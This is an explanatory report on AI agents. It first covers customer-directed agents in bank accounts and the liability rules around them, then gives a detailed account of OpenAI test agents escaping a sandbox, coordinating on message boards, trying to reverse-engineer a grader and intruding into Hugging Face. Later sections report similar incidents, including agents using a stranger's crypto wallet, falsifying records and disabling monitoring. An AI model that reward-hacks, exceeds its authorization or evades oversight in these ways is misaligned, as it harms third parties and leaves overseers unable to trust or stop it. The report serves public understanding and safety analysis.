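The simpler way is for the customer to give the agent their username and password. The agent then logs in on the bank's website and can do whatever the customer can do there, including paying bills and sending money. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* points out that such an agent has no limits of its own and leaves no separate audit trail. If the bank also sends a one-time code, the customer has to pass that on too, which defeats the code's purpose.

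The other way for an agent to get account data is through a data-sharing service such as Plaid, which connects banks to financial apps. Some customers give Plaid their bank login. Others log in on the bank's own site and approve the connection there, so Plaid doesn't need to hold the password. Plaid then passes the data to the agent. JPMorgan Chase lets customers share balances and similar data this way, but not move money or pay bills. According to *AI in banking*, a blog post by the banking software company Backbase, subscribers to OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro plan have been able to connect accounts at more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid since May.

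Software was reading bank data on a large scale before these products existed. JPMorgan received about 1.89 billion data requests from Plaid and similar companies in June 2025, and only 13% were prompted by something a customer had just done, according to the newspaper Al Bayan, which cited CNBC's description of an internal memo. Banks are used to automated access, but they now object to software that logs in as the customer and can move money.

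### What banks have confirmed

The story became widely known on October 22, when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that major banks were detecting unauthorized agents inside customer accounts. Here "unauthorized" mostly means that the bank had not approved the agent, although the customer had. The evidence for her main claims varies a great deal:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan, Citi and Schwab block agents that log in as customers | The companies, on the record |
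| Morgan Stanley has begun blocking agents | Unnamed sources |
| Some agents contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users | Unnamed sources |
| Many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity | Unnamed sources, including a bank executive |

A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This is consistent with the report that the bank blocks agents, because the agents its customers send are not necessarily rogue.

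In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills later narrowed her claim, saying the agents were not hacking or draining accounts and were largely following their users' instructions. She gave an example of one that went further, calling a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder.

That example is hard to judge without the customer's original request. Someone who tells an agent to get a fee refunded may not expect it to phone the bank, but a phone call is a reasonable way to do the job. The bank doesn't see what the customer told the agent, so an agent following a vague instruction can look as if it is acting on its own. Software was already seeking refunds for customers years ago. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* describes a chatbot called Fee Fighter that logged in to customers' accounts, disputed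 charges and won almost $1 million in refunds.

The agent may also have exceeded its instructions. Even then, the customer could still change the password and the bank could still block the login. None of these reports describes an agent that people tried and failed to remove from an account.

### How often Schwab blocks agents

Only the brokerage Charles Schwab has given a figure. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. National Law Review interprets this as 10 to 20 a week, while PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* says dozens.

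Wurster may have meant the number of blocks for each agent. If Schwab blocked five agents 20 times a week each, that would be about 5,200 blocks a year, which is still small for a company that holds $13.3 trillion in client assets. Wurster said "it's not many", and thought this was because people don't use agents that way in their financial lives (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Major US banks take steps after report*).

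The count leaves out any agent that Schwab did not recognise. Banks could also be seeing more attempts than Schwab, because customers may have more reason to send an agent to the account they pay bills from than to an investment account. But Schwab's figure is better evidence of scale than the Axios report, which gives no number of agents or accounts.

PYMNTS also reports that 37% of AI "power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing money. This is consistent with Wurster, because power users are unusually heavy users and managing money can mean just asking a chatbot about a budget.

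### Customers' agents and rogue agents

The bank executive who spoke to Mills said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue and gained access. But a banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' credentials, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

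Both descriptions could be accurate. A bank can often recognise software from technical signs, such as the data centre it connects from, but it cannot tell from those signs what the customer asked for. A bank that blocks every agent does not need to know this, but it also turns away agents that customers chose.

David Sacks, whom CBS News calls the White House AI czar, wrote on X that most of the activity Axios described was customers sharing credentials with agents such as Muse. He said this might break a bank's terms, but the cases were "in no way cyberattacks".

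On the published evidence, Sacks is right about most of these cases, but his answer is less useful to a bank deciding whether to allow a particular login. A criminal's agent with a stolen password and a customer's agent with a password the customer shared both present valid credentials, and the bank has to decide before it knows which it is dealing with. Sacks also says little about an authorised agent that does something the customer never wanted.

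Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could move a customer's money to an online account, some of which pay 3.3% to 5%. Banks rely on low-interest deposits to fund loans, and National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost them $47 billion a year.

Not all bankers expect this. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the idea "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online quickly (Bill Pan, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*, 2026). He underestimates how many people never get round to it, and an agent would do it for them. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, called Smart Cash. The security risk is real whatever the banks' motives, but those motives are a reason to check whether a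 restriction goes further than security requires.

### Read-only access

Most banks have settled on read-only access or are moving toward it. Such an agent could tell a customer that they spend too much on restaurants, but it could not pay a bill. In The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), Sacks calls read-only access "a sensible interim step" and considers full write access a different category of risk. He would like banks to eventually support agents that act for customers, and he points to American Express, whose authorised connection in Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access.

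Schwab plans to offer read-only connections through MCP. MCP does not make a connection read-only by itself, so the protection would depend on the permissions Schwab sets. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Google's Gemini also now has a read-only feature for analysing spending, and that Anthropic launched a similar tool in November.

Read-only access is a good fit for budgeting, and it prevents an agent from making a mistaken transfer through that connection. But it leaves several problems:

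- A customer who wants bills paid still has a reason to share the password, and the password gives full access.
- An agent with a stored card number can spend money in a shop without logging in to the bank.
- A prompt injection could still make an agent leak the account data.

Payment systems in several countries already apply the principle of least privilege by offering a level of access between read-only and full. Citi's *Agentic Commerce A New Chapter for Instant Payments* describes electronic mandates in India, Brazil, Hong Kong and Australia that let a customer authorise payments only to a named recipient, up to a set amount and at a set frequency. An agent with a mandate to pay an electricity company up to $150 a month could pay the wrong bill, but it could not empty the account.

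Nothing comparable is close to becoming standard for agents at US banks. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when an agent is acting for a customer, but the protocol would not by itself limit what the agent can do. A 2024 federal rule would have required banks to share data with companies that customers authorise, but a court blocked its enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. Open issues include who can act as a customer's authorised representative, which could determine whether banks must deal with agents at all.

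### Who pays when an agent moves money

In the United States, a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer depends mainly on Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets out limits on how much the customer can lose. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it.

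BankersOnline's *Part 1005* includes an exception for shared access. A transfer is not unauthorized if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorized. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* counts PINs and "other means" of starting a transfer as means of access, so an online banking password almost certainly counts.

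The exception applies when the customer has given someone the password, even if that person then ignores the customer's instructions. A customer who shares a login with an agent and asks it only to review spending would therefore probably bear the loss if the agent sent money to the wrong account. The customer could argue that an AI agent is not a "person". But the bank could reply that if the agent is only a tool, the customer made the transfer, so it still would not be unauthorized.

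Fraud changes the result. In CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, the regulator explains that a customer whom a fraudster tricks into revealing account details has not "furnished" access. Applied to agents, the rules suggest the following:

| What happens | Is the transfer unauthorized under Regulation E? |
|---|---|
| The customer shares a password and the agent pays the wrong person | Probably not, so the customer bears the loss |
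| The agent moves money to the customer's own savings account against instructions | Probably not, and the customer still has the money |
| The customer tells the bank to stop accepting the agent, but it makes another transfer | Probably yes, so the limits on the customer's loss apply |
| A fake agent tricks the customer into entering a password | Yes |
| A prompt injection makes a genuine agent pay a thief | Unclear, because the customer shared the password willingly but a thief caused the transfer |

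Cancelling a subscription to an agent may therefore not be enough. The customer also needs to tell the bank that the agent is no longer authorised, and changing the password would stop it from logging in again.

In November, several banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do. Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on November 24, allow agents at the customer's "own risk" and treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised. Chase will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own from January 1, 2027. Citi, PNC and Citizens made similar changes, and TechRadar reports that Citi's terms apply even if someone hacks the agent. In October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had described the change as a "liability transfer" that customers should understand.

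Citi's new terms partly restate existing practice. Before the dispute, Citibank's wire transfer terms already treated any request made with valid credentials as authorised, regardless of who was logged in. According to TechRadar, Citi said the new terms make customers responsible when they choose to give an agent access. A customer tricked by a fake agent into revealing a password could still have a claim under Regulation E.

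The company that makes the agent could also be responsible. At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). One advantage is that the provider can change how the agent behaves and may have a record of what the customer asked for, while the bank sees only the transfer. This is one official's view, not a rule. Bank of America is still working with agent providers on who should be liable. In the meantime, it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Lawyers expect lawsuits to test how far consumer protection law covers agents, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes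 For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

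## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They used credentials that nobody had given them, whereas the agents in customers' bank accounts mostly used passwords supplied by the customers. No person directed the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills, and many of them wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

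Two reports published on August 26 give most of the detail. OpenAI's technical report covers the security failures and the models' training, and describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

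### The test and its sandbox

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a system using one specified weakness in a program. As proof, it retrieves a "flag", which is arbitrary data stored on that system. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure what the models could do without them.

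Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But agents often need ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them all fetch these through its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial program that stores and supplies software. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many research agents used the same credential for it. An agent could also see traces of what other agents had fetched through Artifactory.

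### Warning signs from May to July

On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task, unrelated to hacking, that depended on files in Google Drive. It could not do the task as intended without internet access, so it tried to get online by attacking Artifactory, but failed. Four days later, another agent, whose task was also unrelated to hacking, needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own.

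By May 26, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly thanks to information in the notes. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time. Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated research run found exposed Hugging Face credentials online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

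Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents took Artifactory offline. Responders then discovered the unauthorised administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the system, removed the shared credential from new research work and blocked the flaws that the agents had used. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the messages between agents. Testing resumed on July 7.

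These fixes closed particular routes, but agents could still reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could still reach the internet. The first agents in Wijk and colleagues' data started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and agents were back on the internet roughly three hours later.

### The intrusion day by day

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory and start a new message board |
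| July 9 | Agents take over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and use it as a base |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| July 11 | Agents upload malicious datasets and then run their own commands on Hugging Face servers |
| July 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| July 13 | Agents download private source code, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |
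| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system |
| July 19 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity in its own research systems and starts stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They also took private data and credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), identified about 17,600 separate actions by the attackers.

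Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. Many other organisations download those files, so an altered one could have spread the attack. The agents did change one private code repository and propose an edit to it, but the edit never went into a release.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to thousands of collaborating agents, which is too high. The 700 include agents that only helped, for example by searching for exposed credentials, so the number that entered Hugging Face's systems may be much lower.

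OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and only a small minority found the board. But most of the agents on it when the attack began joined in. Of the 533 agents that were active then and had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part.

### How the agents worked together

The main message board was a set of folders in Artifactory, and each message was a folder's name. An agent started the board after concluding that its task was impossible, and used the first post to ask for ideas. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages.

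The next morning, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, which let it work for longer. The first agent sent it a file of notes. The second agent then handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. Agents announced a "HOLD" or a "VETO" to avoid disrupting each other's work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

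The arrangements did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Wijk and colleagues also warn that the AI tools they used to read the records may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

Even so, the group learned things that no agent could have learned alone. The agents tried to find out how ExploitGym graded their work, but an agent normally stopped running once it submitted its answer. Some agents that were nearly out of budget therefore left behind small programs to report to the board when grading began. This could make an agent fail its own task, and the agent would no longer be running to use what the program reported. Other agents recruited volunteers for such experiments. In a related experiment, one agent pressed a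 reluctant volunteer to "please honor commit", arguing that the volunteer had already lost its own chance of a passing score. One of the grading experiments revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader.

### The check that did not exist

The agents had little need to attack anyone, because they worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the right flag for any task without completing it. In a summary for Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) says this took them less than four hours.

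But the agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, and they concluded that a second check would examine the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the nonexistent check. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find private data showing how the grader worked.

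OpenAI's first public explanation, in July, was that its models had worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning about the grader was the more important motive, since the agents could already produce flags and many were convinced their tasks had no legitimate solution.

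This difference is mostly one of emphasis. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though the investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. Both reports describe agents trying to get a better score, and neither describes agents trying to make money or copy their own model to other computers.

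### What the agents wrote about permission

The investigators could read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. A chain of thought is useful evidence of why an agent acted, but it may not be a complete account.

The task instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another recognised that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

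A few agents held back. One recognised the uploaded datasets as malicious and declined to take part. Another found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to do either but continued the intrusion.

One agent had found a way to send email from the hijacked application at Modal. It considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access, but was unsure whether this was appropriate, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied. The agent that objected used the name 38148C, as did the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and worked out how to use a malicious dataset.

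These agents looked to each other for permission. One reasoned that it could try some cloud credentials because the board had not prohibited it. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that it had no user to notify. Giving agents a clear way to report problems might therefore help, but only if they consider using it.

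### Reward hacking

OpenAI mainly attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Reward hacking arises from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader, usually a program, scores the results. Training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. If the grader cannot distinguish a cheat from an honest solution, training reinforces both.

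In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, although it could send inputs to a hidden copy and observe the outputs. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, submitted that copy as its own work, and received a positive reward in training. In another case, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular update time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time, and also received a positive reward.

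After the attack, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from the training runs behind the research model. It found that cheating had risen during training, and that in one run agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply in one run. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks they extended this collaboration to channels it had not approved.

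### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work on a task.

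Wijk and colleagues likewise blame impossible tasks, citing an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into as intended. That estimate is higher than OpenAI's 22%, possibly because an agent can produce a correct answer by another route. Wijk and colleagues add that OpenAI launched a very large number of agents at once and gave some of them enough budget to work for days, so the agents had time to organise.

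OpenAI also points to the missing safeguards. In a later version of the test, it gave agents the harness and instructions that its coding agent Codex uses in ordinary products, and attacks on systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. These are preliminary results from OpenAI's own experiments. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents, about seven would still have taken part, and one agent with working credentials could do a lot of damage.

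### Altered records and the limits of the independent report

The two reports seem to conflict on whether agents managed to falsify the records of their actions. The agents developed ways to make a record show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found successful examples in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive.

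Both statements may be accurate if the logs correctly recorded what each agent sent and received, but not what the computer did in between. A reviewer who relied on such a log would still be misled, so Wijk and colleagues' description is more useful for judging whether monitoring can be trusted. All the examples they found were small tests, but they acknowledge that they could have missed better-hidden ones.

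The reports agree that the agents mainly tried to fool an automated grader and rarely tried to deceive people. In one exception, an agent described the proposed edit to Hugging Face's code as temporary network diagnostics.

The second report was not fully independent. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information. The investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They disclose that they made some editorial decisions to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them.

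A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested that the law should require independent investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI let the investigators return twice and gave them more data each time, but it could have refused. An investigation required by law would not depend on the company's goodwill.

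### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face ended the attack after detecting the intrusion itself, largely with the help of AI. On July 13, it locked the agents out and asked Modal to remove them from the hijacked application. Some of the remaining agents mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and waited for the service to recover.

The attack had already weakened by then. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down but do not know what it was, and OpenAI's report does not explain it. Hugging Face may have been lucky, because the agents could otherwise have continued at full strength for another day.

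The agents' narrow aims also limited the harm. They had enough access to disrupt Hugging Face's services, but they were looking for information about a test.

OpenAI did not stop the attack, because it did not know that its agents were responsible. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents broke into more of OpenAI's research systems and set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role in the intrusion. Some ran on a different research model and regained administrator rights with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping the earlier agents had not been enough to secure the system.

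OpenAI then shut down the test, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model. On July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) had disclosed its part in the attack.

### Negligent security or misaligned behaviour

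One reading of the case is that OpenAI ran dangerous tests carelessly. Its staff knew on June 27 that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network, but let the run continue. A week later, they learned that agents had taken over Artifactory completely, and testing resumed within two days. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

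The flaws the agents found in Artifactory were previously unknown, so nobody could have repaired them in advance. But OpenAI could have cut the connection between the sandboxes and Artifactory sooner, as it did on July 20, without knowing about any particular flaw. It was careless to let the June run continue and to resume testing in July, especially when the tests were of hacking ability with safeguards switched off.

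The other reading is that the models were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims their developers did not intend. Poor security let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. Agents had already attacked Artifactory during a spreadsheet task in May, cheating had increased during training, and in July many agents recognised the limits of their task and broke them anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

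OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Although the scale of the attack was new, much of the behaviour behind it was already familiar, and the causes were less unusual than this phrase suggests. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, and agents had been leaving each other notes for two months.

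The evidence supports both readings. Better isolation could have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have changed the model's tendency to break out when it could not complete a task. In a well-isolated test, OpenAI could have seen the same attempts by reading the records, without anyone else being harmed. If it had watched only the scores and the network traffic, it could have missed much of the problem and trained later models in the same way.

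The misalignment was also limited. The agents were trying to pass a test, some of them refused to go further, and ordinary product instructions greatly reduced the behaviour. This looks more like a learned habit of cheating than hostility toward people. But when agents are this good at hacking, the habit can seriously harm anyone who has something that looks useful for raising their score. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

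Only OpenAI has been able to study how training produced the habit. METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For more thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Such experiments could show whether rewarded cheating, training in collaboration or something else led the agents to attack outside systems, and whether OpenAI's changes to training address the cause.

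## Other unauthorized actions by AI developers' agents

The Hugging Face intrusion was the most serious of many cases in 2026 in which agents run by AI developers or their testers reached external systems without permission. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases. Most of the well-documented cases happened in training or testing, often with safeguards off. They show that such behaviour is no longer rare inside AI companies, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

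### Dates and delays

In several cases, months passed before the public heard:

| Case | When (2026) | Setting | What the agents reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Hacking test | A third party's machine | About eight months |
| Anthropic, three other models | From April | Hacking tests | Systems of three organisations | Up to four months |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18 | Testing, according to California's lawsuit | Public and non-public files | 84 days to tell the government |
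| OpenAI, four cases published in October | June | Testing | A cryptocurrency wallet and a government health site, among others | About four months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 25–28 | Hacking test | An open-source project and its maintainers | One week |
| OpenAI, training run | September 20 | Training | An outside chatbot | Five days |

These delays are measured from when the incident happened, not when the developer discovered it, so a long delay can reflect slow detection rather than secrecy. For example, a developer that discovers a June incident in September and reports it the next day still has a delay of three months.

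### Messages on public websites

OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a German wiki, much as other agents had done on Artifactory inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Reuters then reported ten more websites that agents had used this way, based on the work of six independent investigators. The sites included a high-school teacher's chemistry site, the personal websites of Polish technology workers and a university's link shortener.

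The agents wrote to these sites without hacking them. Many were wikis or had comment sections where visitors could write, and what the agents left there resembled spam. But the agents' instructions did not allow them to write to the sites. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, told Reuters that models restricted to reading would have to "get clever in terms of leaving information behind".

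The harm to each site was small, and OpenAI ranks spam-like activity below break-ins in its review. OpenAI confirmed the wiki case in September, after the press had reported it. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

### Government websites

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agents opened public and non-public files on June 18 in a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that delivers the country's health and social payments. OpenAI told the government on September 10, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The portal holds statistics, so the case is not evidence that agents read patients'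 records.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the agents "interacted" with the sites in unexpected ways. Albanese, however, said the confirmation showed there were "dozens" of cases of agents accessing information without authorization, according to A News. The distinction matters because much of what these agencies publish is open to anyone, so an agent can interact with their websites without gaining unauthorized access.

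The same day, OpenAI confirmed 53 instances in which images that users had given ChatGPT ended up on public image-hosting sites. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. The agents exposed private material here rather than obtaining it, and the owners of the hosting sites may not have noticed anything wrong.

### A training run that did not shut down

On September 20, OpenAI was training an internal research model on search tasks, with filters meant to limit the model's internet access. The filters did not block the training environment's DNS resolver, the service that looks up the internet addresses of websites. The model sent queries through the resolver and reached a public chatbot outside OpenAI.

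OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

There was no known damage to outside systems, and asking a chatbot for help is mild compared with breaking into a company's systems. The failed shutdown is more worrying, because OpenAI would rely on the same kind of mechanism to stop an agent doing something worse. Two and a half hours can be a long time, since the agents at Hugging Face took under 13 hours to spread across several groups of servers.

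### OpenAI's reports from September and October

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

Four more followed in mid-October, all from June. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes what happened:

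- An agent found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. It considered whether this was allowed, then reasoned that the wallet's details were public, that somebody would probably steal the money anyway and that the owner might have abandoned it.
- An agent with instructions to look up public information got into an organisation's internal system (critical). It changed the system, kept its access after the changes had been undone, and downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables. It did not tell the evaluators.
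- An agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website (critical). The site had blocked its first request, and it kept trying until it found a way around the block.
- An agent in an environment that should have had no internet access used outside services to get online. It went on developing the method after it had found another way to answer, and even after it had finished the task.

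In the last case, the agent kept breaking rules even though it had a legitimate way to complete its task. This does not fit the usual explanation that an agent breaks rules because it cannot otherwise complete its task.

OpenAI has also reported that its agents interfered with systems meant to monitor them, according to *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026).

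### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's incidents all happened in hacking tests in which, as in ExploitGym, the agent had to retrieve a flag. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. No prompt stated which systems Claude could attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three cases, and ITPro gives details of the fourth:

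- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four separate runs, it attacked the real one and carried on after recognising that the company existed. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for software written in Python. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
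- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It then broke into a third party's machine and collected credentials until it had used up its budget.

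In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic revised this in September after a fuller analysis. It reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it continue. It says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

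In most reruns using the same method, the research model did not stop the attack, so it may have ended the original attack by chance.

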